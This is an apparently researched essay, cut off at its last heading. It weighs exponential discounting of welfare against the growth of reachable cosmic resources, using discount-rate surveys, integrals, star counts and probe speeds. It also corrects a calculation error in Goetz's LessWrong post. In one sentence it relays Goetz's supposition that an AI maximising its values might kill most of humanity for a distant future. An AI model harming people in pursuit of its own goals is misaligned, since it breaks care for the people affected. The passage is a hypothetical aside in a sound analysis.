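# Does Exponential Discounting Outweigh the Growth of Reachable Cosmic Resources?

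## The question and the quantities it compares

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of a benefit by a constant percentage for each year of delay, so the same good counts for slightly less next year and far less in a thousand years. Economists apply it to money when they appraise dams, railways or climate policy. Applying it to welfare itself implies a moral claim, that a happy life in the year 3000 matters less than an equally happy life today simply because it comes later. This claim affects how much the rest of the universe matters to anyone who wants as much welfare as possible, because the resources a spreading civilisation can reach grow with time while the weight on what it does with them shrinks.

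Without a discount, the universe wins easily. The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on what humanity forgoes while the stars shine on nothing. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might draw 10^42 computing operations a second from each, and he puts the human brain at 10^17 a second or less. Dividing the one by the other gives about 10^38 simulated human lives for every century in which the supercluster lies unused, or roughly 10^29 for every second. Readers who doubt that a simulated life counts can take his more cautious version, with ten billion flesh-and-blood people around each star. That still comes to more than 10^13 lives a second, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. (He sets aside a larger published estimate, 10^46 lives a century, because it assumes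 that all the lost entropy could have done useful work.)

Any present concern looks tiny beside figures like these, and Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put nearly all effort into making sure that colonisation eventually happens. Many people find such conclusions intolerable, and a common remedy is to discount later welfare. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic version of the objection, which doesn't involve space. Suppose that only the present generation can make an investment, and that each unit it gives up yields a small benefit every year for ever. If later benefits count in full, their sum has no limit, so whatever the generation invests, short of its entire income, it ought to invest more. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

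Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper founded the modern theory of saving, wrote in that paper that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". But Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point to a more personal passage, printed in 1931, in which he says of the world's eventual cooling and death that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Bostrom first states his argument assuming no time-discounting, then adds that his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, though he does not say how much.

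### Discount factor, half-life and discounted value

At a discount rate ρ, a benefit t years away is multiplied by a discount factor of e^(−ρt). This factor halves every ln 2/ρ years, which is about 69 years at a rate of 1% a year and 693 years at 0.1%.

Small discount rates produce enormous ratios over long periods. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) tabulates how many future benefits equal one present benefit. At 1%, the number is 2.7 after a century and 145 after five centuries. At 5%, it is 131.5 after a century and more than 39 billion after five. (Cowen compounds annually. The continuous formula used here gives 72 billion, but the difference matters little at this scale.) Cowen takes this as an argument against discounting welfare, and repeats an example he devised with the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a 21-year-old learns that she must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra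 once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At 1% over 2,000 years, one unit of welfare in Cleopatra's time equals about 485 million units now.

To value a whole future, add up every moment's value after multiplying it by its discount factor. If v(t) is the value that the world produces per year at time t, its discounted value is

W = ∫ v(t) e^(−ρt) dt, from now onward.

When v is constant, this equals v/ρ. At a 1% discount rate, a world with constant output is therefore worth 100 years of that output, and Arrow's endless stream of benefits, α a year for each unit given up, is worth only α/ρ. If α is no greater than ρ, the benefits are worth no more than the sacrifice, so the first generation need not make it.

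Arrow's stream is constant, but the resources of an expanding civilisation grow. If a future is M times more valuable than the present, discounting at rate ρ cancels that advantage after ln M/ρ years. Bostrom's cautious estimate for the supercluster is 10^23 people, about 10^13 times the present population, and a 1% rate cancels that factor in about 3,000 years. His figure for simulated minds is 10^15 times larger still, which extends the time to only about 6,450 years. Light takes more than a hundred million years to cross the supercluster, so at 1% the distant part of Bostrom's total is worth almost nothing, even on generous estimates. The same holds in the long run for any steady expansion, because the speed of light limits growth to a power of time, and an exponential discount eventually outruns such growth.

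However, "eventually" leaves the date unspecified. The Sun is eight light-minutes away and emits far more energy than humanity now uses, so a civilisation need not wait thousands of years to begin collecting that energy.

### Time, wealth and risk

People discount the future for several reasons. Pure time preference, written ρ, means counting welfare for less merely because it comes later. Discounting for wealth means counting an extra pound for less because it goes to someone richer, as it would if people in 2100 are richer than people today. The Ramsey rule combines the two by setting the yearly discount rate on money equal to ρ plus η times the yearly growth rate of consumption per head. Here η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves that benefit. Discounting for risk allows for the chance that a benefit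 never arrives. If a catastrophe has a constant yearly chance r of wiping out everything that would have followed, the probability that the future survives to time t is e^(−rt). This has the same form as a discount factor, so r adds to ρ.

The Stern Review, the study of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, discounts future welfare at 0.1% a year. Beard and Kaczmarek note that this rate reflects only the background risk of human extinction and adds nothing merely because welfare comes later. The Review discounts money at 1.4% a year, and with η at 1, nearly all of that comes from expected growth. Beard and Kaczmarek caution that the risk term should cover only dangers that the choice at hand doesn't affect. If an act raises or lowers the chance of extinction, the welfare at stake should be counted as a cost or benefit of that act.

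For a maximiser of discounted welfare, the wealth term largely drops out. It adjusts for the fact that an extra pound brings less welfare to a rich person, and an agent that already counts in units of welfare doesn't need that adjustment (how much welfare vast resources can produce is a separate matter). The return on capital doesn't settle the rate either. A pound invested today yields more than a pound next year, which is a good reason to discount pounds, but as Cowen observes, welfare can't be invested to earn interest. Discount rates for money therefore tend to make people seem to care less about later welfare than they do, and most published rates are for money.

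### The rates that people have proposed

Two surveys supply most of the useful numbers. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what values they would recommend to an international body judging projects that span generations, and 180 gave a figure for pure time preference. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. Only 14 gave a figure for pure time preference, so their median is a rough guide at best. The half-lives and remaining weights below follow from the formulas above.

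| Rate per year | Whose rate, or what it measures | Discounts | Half-life | Weight left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure time preference, commonest answer of economists (Drupp and colleagues) | welfare | none | 1 |
| 0.075% | Pure time preference, median philosopher (Nesje and colleagues) | welfare | 924 years | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | Stern Review, extinction risk (Beard and Kaczmarek) | welfare | 693 years | 0.37 |
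| 0.5% | Pure time preference, median economist (Drupp and colleagues) | welfare | 139 years | 0.007 |
| 0.8% | Average real return on government bills, 1900–2016 (Drupp and colleagues) | money | 87 years | 3 × 10^−4 |
| 1.1% | Pure time preference, mean of economists (Drupp and colleagues) | welfare | 63 years | 2 × 10^−5 |
| 1.4% | Stern Review, full rate (Drupp and colleagues) | money | 50 years | 8 × 10^−7 |
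| 1.8% | Average real return on government bonds, 1900–2016 (Drupp and colleagues) | money | 39 years | 2 × 10^−8 |
| 2% | Full rate, median economist (Drupp and colleagues) | money | 35 years | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 4.5% | Nordhaus, full long-term rate (Drupp and colleagues) | money | 15 years | 3 × 10^−20 |

William Nordhaus, whose DICE model of climate and the economy made him Stern's chief opponent in this debate, arrived at 4.5% by matching how markets and savers behave. The figure dates from the years around the Stern Review. Barrage and Nordhaus, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, list discount rates among the major changes in the 2023 version of the model. The bond and bill returns describe the safest investments. Shares also pay a premium for risk, which Drupp and colleagues say should not be included in a rate for benefits already adjusted for risk.

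The surveys' best-known result is that economists and philosophers agree on a full discount rate of about 2%, with a mean of 2.27% in both groups, but this rate applies to money. Nesje and colleagues found that philosophers favor a significantly lower rate of pure time preference than economists do. Economists also disagree widely among themselves about pure time preference, with answers from zero to 8% and 38% of them at 0.1% or below. Their median is 0.5%, so using their 2% full rate to discount welfare would undervalue the year 3000 by a factor of more than two million. An expert's pure time preference also can't be inferred from their full rate, because many economists adjust the full rate for uncertainty or for considerations outside the Ramsey rule. Applying the rule to each economist's own inputs gives a median of 3%, a full point above what they recommend.

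### A reinforcement learner's discount

Artificial agents often discount future rewards by design. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the designer usually fixes a factor γ a little below 1 and multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps.

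The yearly discount rate is −N ln γ for N steps a year, so it depends on how long a step is. With one step a day, γ = 0.99 gives a continuous rate of about 370% a year. (A continuous rate can exceed 100%; this one leaves a weight of e^(−3.7), or about 2.5%, after one year.) With one step a second, the effective horizon is 100 seconds and the yearly rate is around 32 million per cent. An agent maximising reward at that rate would give almost no weight to rewards a week away, let alone to resources around other stars. To match a rate of 1% a year, which philosophers consider a high pure time preference, a designer would need γ ≈ 0.99997 with daily steps or γ ≈ 0.9999999997 with one-second steps.

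These conversions describe what the training procedure optimises. The value of γ does not settle the empirical question of whether a trained system ends up with preferences over calendar time, or at what rate it discounts.

### Two senses of "negligible"

The claim that discounting makes the far future negligible may mean that everything more than 1,000 years from now makes up a tiny share of total discounted value. If yearly value never changes, that share is e^(−1,000ρ), shown in the last column of the table. It is 37% when ρ is 0.1% a year and less than one part in 20,000 when ρ is 1%.

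The claim may also mean that all the extra value that growth and settlement could ever add is small compared with the value of the present world. The natural measure of the present world's value is today's yearly welfare continued unchanged forever, which is worth 1/ρ years of present welfare. That is 1,000 years at 0.1%, 100 at 1%, and only 22 at 4.5%. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a pure time preference and argue that it would weaken the obligation to prevent human extinction only slightly, but whether that is true depends on the rate, which they don't specify.

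Expansion can be very valuable even if the far future accounts for little of the total value. Suppose that the world's yearly value stays level for 300 years, then rises a millionfold and stays there, and take ρ = 1%. Value after the year 3000 is then only about 0.09% of the total, so an agent discounting at this rate could ignore it with almost no loss by its own values. But the weight on year 300 is e^(−3), or about 5%, and 5% of a million is 50,000, so the expansion is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present world continued forever.

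The size of the rise matters, but its date matters far more. A millionfold rise outweighs the present if it comes within about 1,380 years at a 1% discount rate, or within 307 years at Nordhaus's 4.5%.

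## Steady expansion through space against a constant discount rate

A civilisation that spreads through space at a steady fraction s of the speed of light reaches a distance of s × t light years after t years. The region within that distance is a sphere, so its volume grows as the cube of its radius. If stars are spread about evenly through it, the number in use grows as t³, and doubling the time gives eight times as many stars.

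Other assumptions give other powers of t. In a flat disc of stars, the number of stars reached grows as t². A civilisation that burnt up each star on arrival could draw only on the stars it had just reached, so its yearly resources would grow as t² in a sphere and as t in a disc. Most stars shine for billions of years, so t³ is the better model for a civilisation that collects their light. The arithmetic is the same for any power, so it's easiest to write t^n and choose n later.

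A sphere with a radius of R light years, whose edge moves outward at s light years per year, grows in volume by a fraction 3s/R each year. To sustain 2% annual growth, the edge must speed up as the sphere widens, and beyond a radius of 150 light years it would have to move faster than light. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calls this point the "light cage limit" and dates it to between 2900 and 3400 for a settled volume that grows by 2% a year. If the edge instead moves at a constant speed from the start, the annual growth rate after t years is 3/t, whatever the speed. It falls to 1% after 300 years and to 0.1% after 3,000.

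Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, reach the same limit from energy demand. Uncertainty about remaining coal, gas or uranium doesn't affect their conclusions, because the geometry of expansion and the speed of light set the final limit. Standard economic models assume steady exponential growth, but Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that this is growth in consumption, and not usually in total welfare.

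### The discounted total

Suppose that settlement begins now and that t years later it yields value at a yearly rate of c × t^n, where c is the rate after one year. With a discount rate of ρ, the discounted value of the whole expansion is

W = c ∫ t^n e^(−ρt) dt = c × n!/ρ^(n+1), from t = 0 onward,

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so that 3! = 6.

The proof uses integration by parts n times. The first step turns the integral of t^n e^(−ρt) into n/ρ times the integral of t^(n−1) e^(−ρt), plus a boundary term. The boundary term is zero at t = 0, because t^n is zero there, and goes to zero as t goes to infinity, because the exponential shrinks faster than any power grows. After n steps, the only integral left is that of e^(−ρt), which equals 1/ρ. For n = 3, the factors are 3/ρ, 2/ρ, 1/ρ and 1/ρ, which multiply to 6/ρ⁴.

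The total is therefore finite for every positive discount rate. Tarsney gets the same result with a hazard rate in place of a discount rate. He considers money spent now on reducing the risk of human extinction, with a constant yearly chance that some later event cancels the benefit. In his model the value at stake grows as the cube of time once settlement begins. Any positive rate of such events eventually outweighs this growth, so the integral would converge even if the universe could support life forever. He does end the model when the last stars burn out, in 10^14 years, but he finds that moving this cut-off anywhere beyond about 10^8 years would almost never change which of his two ways of spending the money comes out ahead. He can also ignore the expansion of the universe, which matters only over billions of years.

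The total value is finite but can still be enormous, and it is very sensitive to the discount rate ρ. The value of a world that never changes is proportional to 1/ρ, so cutting ρ from 1% to 0.1% makes it ten times as large. The value of a cubic expansion is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, so the same cut makes it ten thousand times as large. The median economist's pure time preference of 0.5% is less than seven times the median philosopher's 0.075%, but the same expansion is worth almost 2,000 times as much at the philosopher's rate.

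The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* discounts the future only by the chance r of extinction in each century. If the Nth century from now is worth N² times the present one, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³, where v is the value of the present century. At r = 20%, or about 0.22% a year, the future is worth 180 present centuries. With the same growth in value but r = 0.02%, it is worth about 250 billion, which is still finite.

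The paper's main purpose is to compare the value of reducing extinction risk at different rates of risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size is worth 4.5 present centuries at the higher rate and about 5 million at the lower one. In this model, prevention is worth less to people who think extinction is likely, though they might expect the opposite, because the future they save is likely to end soon anyway.

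### When the value arrives

The discounted flow of value, t^n e^(−ρt), rises for n/ρ years (3/ρ for a sphere) and then falls. It peaks when the yearly growth rate of resources, n/t, has fallen to the discount rate, ρ. Until then, each year's new stars more than make up for the extra year's discount.

The mean date of the value, with each year weighted by its discounted value, is (n + 1)/ρ, or 4/ρ for a sphere. The share that falls after T years, with n = 3 and x = ρT, is

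e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6).

In an unchanging world the share would be e^(−x) alone, so the bracket is the factor by which expansion increases it. At a discount rate of 1% and T = 1,000 years, x is 10 and the bracket is about 228, so cubic growth raises the far future's share from less than 0.005% to about 1%.

| Discount rate per year | Peak of discounted flow (years) | Mean date (years) | 99% of value has arrived by (years) | Share after 1,000 years |
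|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,045 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 600 | 800 | 2,009 | 27% |
| 1% | 300 | 400 | 1,005 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 150 | 200 | 502 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| 5% | 60 | 80 | 201 | 4 × 10^−18 |
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 100 | 6 × 10^−39 |

The years in the table are measured from the start of settlement. They don't depend on how fast settlement spreads or how many stars there are, because those affect only c, which cancels out of every share and date.

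The far future holds most of the value at discount rates below about 0.37% and less than 1% of it at rates above about 1%. Its share falls from nearly all at 0.1% to about three parts in a million at 2%, and many of the economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues gave rates within that range. Even at 0.1%, 99% of the value arrives within about 10,000 years. A front moving at the speed of light covers about a tenth of the Milky Way's diameter in that time, so other galaxies add practically nothing at that discount rate.

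The growth exponent n matters less than the discount rate. At a 1% discount rate, the share of discounted value that arrives after 1,000 years is 0.28% when n = 2, 1.0% when n = 3 and 2.9% when n = 4. Raising n by one makes the mean date of that value later by 1/ρ years, which is a century at 1%.

Delaying the start of settlement by d years multiplies its discounted value by e^(−ρd). At a discount rate of 1%, a 200-year delay leaves 13.5% of the value. The share of the remaining value that arises more than 1,000 years from now rises from 1% to about 4%, because every stage of the expansion happens 200 years later. In absolute terms, the value arising after 1,000 years still falls to little more than half of what it was, because the total is about seven times smaller.

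### Goetz's argument

The best-known informal version of the argument is Phil Goetz's *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Goetz argues that an agent that maximises discounted utility has no reason to care about the future, because exponential discounting "trumps geometric expansion into space". He tries to prove this with a model, choosing most of its assumptions to favour later value.

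Goetz treats the Milky Way as a flat disc 100,000 light years across with 100 billion stars, whose density falls linearly from the centre to zero at the rim. A civilisation starts at the centre and spreads outward at the speed of light. It already has the best technology that physics allows, and it never uses up a star. After t years it has about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars in use, and its yearly utility is proportional to that number. Goetz then drops the second term, which accounts for the thinning of stars towards the rim. This simplification also favours later value.

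Goetz bases the discount rate on the return on investments, which he assumes double in value every ten years. A benefit therefore loses half its weight with each decade of delay, which gives a continuous rate of a = ln 2/10, or 0.0693 a year. Leaving out the constant 120, the total is the integral of t²e^(−at), which by the formula above equals 2/a³, or about 6,006. Goetz reports that the first ten years contribute about 5,805 of this and all later years only 3.3%. He concludes that a maximiser of this kind "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". As a consolation, he adds that an AI with such values might neglect space but wouldn't kill most of humanity to protect a distant future.

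### The recalculation

The total of 6,006 is right, but the split is reversed. The integral of t²e^(−at) from 0 to T is 2/a³ minus e^(−aT)(T²/a + 2T/a² + 2/a³). At ten years the subtracted term is about 5,805, which leaves about 200, so the first ten years contribute 3.3% of the total and later years contribute 96.7%. Goetz seems to have evaluated the antiderivative at ten years and forgotten to subtract its value at zero.

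The discounted flow over the first few decades shows why the correct figures make more sense. It is 100 × 1/2 = 50 at 10 years, 100 at 20, 112.5 at 30, 100 again at 40 and about 78 at 50. The flow rises at first because resources quadruple between years 10 and 20 while the discount only halves their weight. It peaks after about 29 years, and its mean date is about 43 years. Goetz's percentages would be close to correct for a century instead of a decade, since about 97% of the value arrives in the first hundred years.

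The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly found this mistake after finding an earlier one. In his original draft, Goetz had put a constant that depended on the discount rate outside the integral, which made the share of value in the first ten years appear to be the same at any rate. Dreaded_Anomaly supplied the correct formula and pointed out that the share depends on the discount rate and is only 3.33% at Goetz's rate. Goetz thanked the commenter, corrected the formula in the post and said that his conclusion still held. He did not accept the new percentage, and this second mistake is still in the post.

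When the two compared results, Dreaded_Anomaly had about 24,008 for the first ten years and 720,667 in total, the same quantities with the factor of 120 left in. "We must be evaluating different integrals," Goetz replied. He argued that if the weight halves every ten years, about half the utility should come in the first ten, so 97% of it couldn't come later. This reasoning works for a constant flow, but Goetz's flow starts at zero and grows for 29 years. When Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, gave the same answer as Dreaded_Anomaly, Goetz suspected a fault in the calculator. Dreaded_Anomaly got the same answer from four other programs and a graphing calculator, and Goetz declined to look into it further because the post had so few votes.

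Goetz's other figure is right. If minds run 100 times faster and discount by the time they experience, the yearly rate becomes 693%, and the share of value after the first ten years is 1.95 × 10^−27. (Whether an agent should discount by experienced time is a separate question.) Because the formula depends only on the product of rate and time, the same share falls after the first thousand years in the original case, where minds run at ordinary speed, and that result is more relevant here. Goetz was wrong about the first decade but right that, at his rate, the far future holds a negligible share of the total value.

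### Where the rate came from

The results depend so strongly on the rate that the choice of 6.93% needs more defence than Goetz gave it. Dreaded_Anomaly also made this point, noting that for any finite date, some discount rate is low enough to make the time up to that date matter. Goetz answered that average investment returns are the correct rate because they reflect the collective judgement of all investors on Earth. But investment returns are a rate for discounting money, and Goetz's rate is about fourteen times the median economist's pure time preference. With cubic growth, that difference changes the total by a factor of nearly 40,000.

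One commenter explained why investors' behaviour can't settle the question. Investors who care only about something they intend to buy in the distant future would still discount every payment at the market rate, because money received sooner earns interest in the meantime. Their trades today would look exactly like those of investors who care less about later years. On this view, a discount rate copied from the market is instrumental and should last only as long as the exponential growth that justifies it.

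Another commenter turned this into an objection to Goetz's premises. Goetz assumes that physics will end exponential growth, but he discounts forever at a rate that comes from exponential growth. If the return on investment instead follows the growth of settled resources, n/t a year, the market discount factor between a starting year t₀ and a later year t is (t₀/t)^n, which exactly cancels the growth in resources. The discounted flow then stays level and its sum grows without limit, the opposite of what Goetz set out to prove. Real returns need not follow resource growth exactly, but a rate based on returns can't stay at 7% when the economy is growing by a fraction of a percent.

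Goetz also argued for a constant rate on the grounds that any other pattern of discounting is inconsistent, and that it would be drastic to build an irrational pattern into an AI. The usual example is an agent that weights a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + t). Offered two units in 10 years or three in 11, it prefers the three, since 3/12 is more than 2/11. Ten years later, when the delays are zero and one year, it takes the two units, because 2 is more than 3/2. An agent with a constant discount rate never reverses its preference in this way.

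This shows less than Goetz needed. The reversal happens because the weights depend on delay from a present that keeps moving. A commenter noted that an agent could attach weights to fixed dates instead, so that the year 2500 has the same weight whenever the agent thinks about it. Such an agent is consistent whatever the shape of its weights, so it needn't discount at a constant rate. Consistency does require a constant rate if the agent must also treat every present moment alike, which is a natural but separate assumption. Even then, the constant rate could be zero.

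### A small share of a large total

Even a correct version of the proof would not support the advice to ignore space. Goetz makes utility proportional to the number of stars in use, so his totals are in star-years. The discounted value of his whole expansion is about 720,000 star-years, while an agent that stays at one star forever gets 1/a, or about 14. Expansion therefore multiplies the discounted total by about 50,000. The first decade alone gives more than 24,000 star-years, so even if 97% of the value had fallen in those ten years, the agent would still have had an overwhelming reason to start expanding immediately.

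The ratio of 50,000 depends heavily on Goetz's generous assumption that his disc has 12,000 stars within ten light years of the starting point. The Sun has only about a dozen in that range. Minds that run 100 times faster are also an exception. At 693% a year, a star 4.2 light years away, about the distance of the Sun's nearest neighbour, has a weight of roughly 2 × 10^−13 by the time a ship travelling at light speed arrives. Such an agent near the Sun could ignore other stars, but because of its extreme discount rate and the distance between stars, not because of the general proof.

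Let τ be the number of years an expansion takes to produce as much value per year as the whole present world. If the expansion's annual value grows as t^n, the ratio of its discounted value to that of the present world continued forever is n!/(ρτ)^n, where ρ is the discount rate. For a steadily expanding sphere, n = 3 and the ratio is 6/(ρτ)³, which is greater than 1 when τ is less than about 1.8/ρ. At a discount rate of 1%, expansion outweighs the present world if its annual value matches the present world's within about 182 years.

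Suppose, for illustration, that τ is ten years. At a discount rate of 1%, the expansion is worth 6,000 times as much as the present world continued forever. Only 1% of that value comes after the first thousand years, but it is still worth about 62 times as much as the present world. At 2%, the expansion is worth 750 times as much as the present world, and the part after a thousand years is worth about a 400th of the present world. Doubling the rate therefore makes the value after a thousand years negligible by comparison, though the expansion as a whole is still worth far more than the present world.

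At 10% the ratio is still 6 if settlement starts immediately, but a 50-year delay would reduce it to about 0.04. At 1% the same delay would leave the expansion worth more than 3,600 times the present.

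## How many stars can be reached, and when

The constant c in the cubic formula depends on how densely stars lie around the Sun and on the settlement speed s. After t years the settled sphere has a volume of (4π/3)s³t³ cubic light-years. If each cubic light-year holds D stars, and settlers use each star's full output from the moment they arrive, the discounted value of the expansion is

W = (4π/3) D s³ × 6/ρ⁴ = 8πD s³/ρ⁴ star-years.

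Near the Sun, D is commonly rounded to 0.004, or one star per 250 cubic light-years. At a discount rate of 1%, an expansion at light speed is worth about 10 million star-years. An expansion at a tenth of light speed is worth about 10,000, a thousandth as much, because the settled volume depends on the cube of the speed. The Sun alone, fully used from now on, is worth 1/ρ, or 100 star-years.

Setting W equal to 1/ρ gives the rate at which all the other stars together add no more than the Sun does alone. The equation reduces to ρ³ = 8πD s³, so

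ρ = (8πD)^(1/3) × s ≈ 0.46s a year.

The other stars are together worth as much as the Sun at a discount rate of 46% a year for expansion at light speed, and 4.6% at a tenth of that speed. At the slower speed, a maximiser that applied Nordhaus's 4.5% rate to welfare would value the rest of the universe at about one more Sun. The ratio of the other stars' value to the Sun's is (0.46s/ρ)³, where s is the speed as a fraction of light speed and ρ is the annual discount rate, so it rises quickly as the rate falls.

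### The Sun's actual neighbours

The round figure for star density is probably too high. Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2021), in *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, used distance measurements from the Gaia satellite to list everything known within 10 parsecs (32.6 light-years) of the Sun. They count 375 stars, including 20 white dwarfs (the cores of dead stars), or about 0.0026 stars per cubic light-year.

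A count over a much larger region agrees. *Counting mass with Gaia* (Lutsenko, Carraro and colleagues, 2025) estimates the density of stars and stellar remnants within 100 parsecs at about 0.040 solar masses per cubic parsec. If an average star has half the Sun's mass, that is about 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year. This lower density reduces every total in star-years by about a third, but the threshold only falls from 0.46s to 0.40s because it depends on the cube root of the density. The figures below still use the rounder and more generous 0.004.

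The formula also treats stars as if they were spread smoothly through space. By this measure, a front moving at light speed reaches a sixtieth of a star after one year, although the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. This doesn't matter when the value comes from thousands of stars. The average distance of the stars, weighted by the value each contributes, is 3s/ρ, which is 300 light-years at light speed and a 1% discount rate. At the threshold, however, it is only about 6.5 light-years, and the Sun has four stellar neighbours within that distance.

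The exact value is a sum over individual stars. A ship reaches a star d light-years away after d/s years, so that star is worth e^(−ρd/s)/ρ. The other stars together are worth as much as the Sun when the sum of e^(−ρd/s) over all of them equals 1. For the Sun's real neighbours, this happens when ρ is about 0.42s, and the three stars of the Alpha Centauri system, which includes Proxima, supply nearly half of the sum. The smooth formula is therefore good enough up to this threshold but increasingly inaccurate above it. It overstates the value of the other stars by a factor of about two when ρ equals s, and by more than twenty when ρ is twice s.

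Stars also differ in brightness. Reylé and colleagues estimate that around 61% of the stars and brown dwarfs on their list are M stars, which are small, red and dim. The Milky Way shines about as brightly as 10^11 Suns but has perhaps 2.5 × 10^11 stars, so its average star gives off about 40% of the Sun's light. Large totals should therefore be multiplied by about 0.4 if energy matters and the number of stars does not. The threshold hardly changes, at about 0.43s, because Sirius, 8.6 light-years away, gives off as much light as about 25 Suns.

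### How fast settlers might travel

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask how quickly a civilisation could spread to other galaxies using only machines that known physics allows. They propose launching small self-copying probes from fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns powered by solar collectors around the Sun, so that a probe needs fuel only to slow down at its destination. They consider probes travelling at 50% of light speed with nuclear fission rockets for braking, 80% with fusion rockets and 99% with antimatter rockets.

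The rocket mass needed for braking rises steeply with speed. To stop a 30-gram payload from 50% of light speed, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes, and from 80% about 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of their design. Dust is thicker inside a galaxy, and they think speeds there could be much lower.

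| Settlement speed | Discounted value at ρ = 1% (star-years) | Rate at which other stars only match the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 23% |
| 80% | 5.1 million | 37% |
| 99% | 9.8 million | 46% |

Raising the speed from 10% to 50% of light speed increases the value 125-fold, while raising it from 80% to 99% less than doubles it. An agent might therefore wait for faster ships. Increasing the speed by a factor of m multiplies the value by m³, and waiting d years multiplies it by e^(−ρd), so waiting is worthwhile if d is less than 3 ln m/ρ. At a discount rate of 1% per year, doubling the speed justifies a wait of up to about 208 years.

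Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region our actions could ever affect loses only about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. An agent that doesn't discount would therefore find it worthwhile to wait a year for an equally small proportional gain in speed. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same delay loses about 50 million times as much value. So discounting makes an agent care less about distant stars, but it also makes the agent hurry to reach the near ones.

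### A late start

Multiplying W by e^(−ρd) and setting the result equal to 1/ρ gives the delay that brings the value of all the other stars down to that of the Sun alone:

d = 3 ln(0.46s/ρ)/ρ.

| Discount rate | Break-even delay at 10% of light speed (years) | At 50% | At light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,500 | 16,000 | 17,600 |
| 0.5% | 1,340 | 2,300 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 460 | 940 | 1,150 |
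| 2% | 130 | 370 | 470 |

(The 0.1% row allows for the thinness of the galaxy's disc, which the next part explains.)

The delays in the table help to assess an objection to assuming cubic growth, which David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *High risk, low reward*, raised with readers of his forum post *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*. If a century's value grows as the cube of its number, counting the present century as the first, the 20th century is worth 8,000 times as much as the present one, and the 100th a million times as much. Thorstad considers this a very strong assumption and says that many economists would reject without review a paper that made it. Cubic growth is more defensible as a description of the distant future, and Tarsney, for example, needs it only "in the long run". But Thorstad argues that nobody should assume it for the next 10 to 20 centuries,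 and a discounter gives those centuries most of the weight.

In the harshest version of this objection, nobody uses any star but the Sun for the next 1,000 to 2,000 years. With ships at a tenth of light speed and a discount rate of 0.1%, the other stars would still be worth about 37,000 times as much as the Sun after a 1,000-year delay and 14,000 times as much after 2,000 years. At 0.5%, they would be worth about five times as much as the Sun after 1,000 years but only 4% as much after 2,000. At 1%, a 1,000-year delay would reduce them to half a percent of the Sun's value, and even with ships at half of light speed they would be worth slightly less than the Sun.

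Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds at discount rates of 1% and above, unless ships travel close to light speed and the delay is near the short end of his range. It makes little difference at the rates that Stern and the median philosopher use. At the median economist's intermediate rate of 0.5%, whether it succeeds depends on the speed of the ships and on whether settlement starts in the year 3000 or 4000.

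One of Thorstad's readers made the opposite complaint about the quadratic growth in his models. Citing Armstrong and Sandberg, the commenter argued that a civilisation intent on gathering resources would expand extremely fast until it had no new resources to reach, so growth should be steep at first and level off later. The commenter added that even a modest share of the Sun's energy suggests humanity could eventually achieve more than a billion times as much per century as it does now. If that is right, most of the early growth takes place around the Sun and doesn't depend on starships. The delay formula leaves out this growth because it compares other stars with a Sun already in full use.

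### Time to develop each star

Settlers can't use a star's full output until they have built collectors around it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors in about 31 years. If every new star takes that long and then runs at full output, the effect is the same as a 31-year delay, which leaves 73% of the value at a discount rate of 1% and 54% at 2%. If each star's output instead approaches its maximum exponentially, with a time constant of m years, the fraction of value left is 1/(1 + ρm), where ρ is the discount rate.

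The loss is much larger if each colony must finish its own development before it sends out ships. If settlers travel five light-years at a time at half of light speed and stop for 31 years at each star, each hop takes 41 years. The front then advances at only 12% of light speed, and the cube of the speed falls by a factor of about 70. An older design for a self-copying probe needed 500 years to reproduce. With stops that long, the front moves at about 1% of light speed and the threshold discount rate drops to about 0.45%, so at a 1% discount rate the other stars add less than a tenth of the Sun's value.

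Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this loss by launching probes straight to distant targets. The probes don't need to refuel on the way, so a civilisation with one star's energy can send them towards a great many stars at about the same time, and their copies could finish colonising the galaxy in two or three generations. The colonisation front then moves at the speed of the ships, so for someone who discounts the future, the launch strategy matters as much as the choice of engine.

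### From the disc to the edge of the reachable universe

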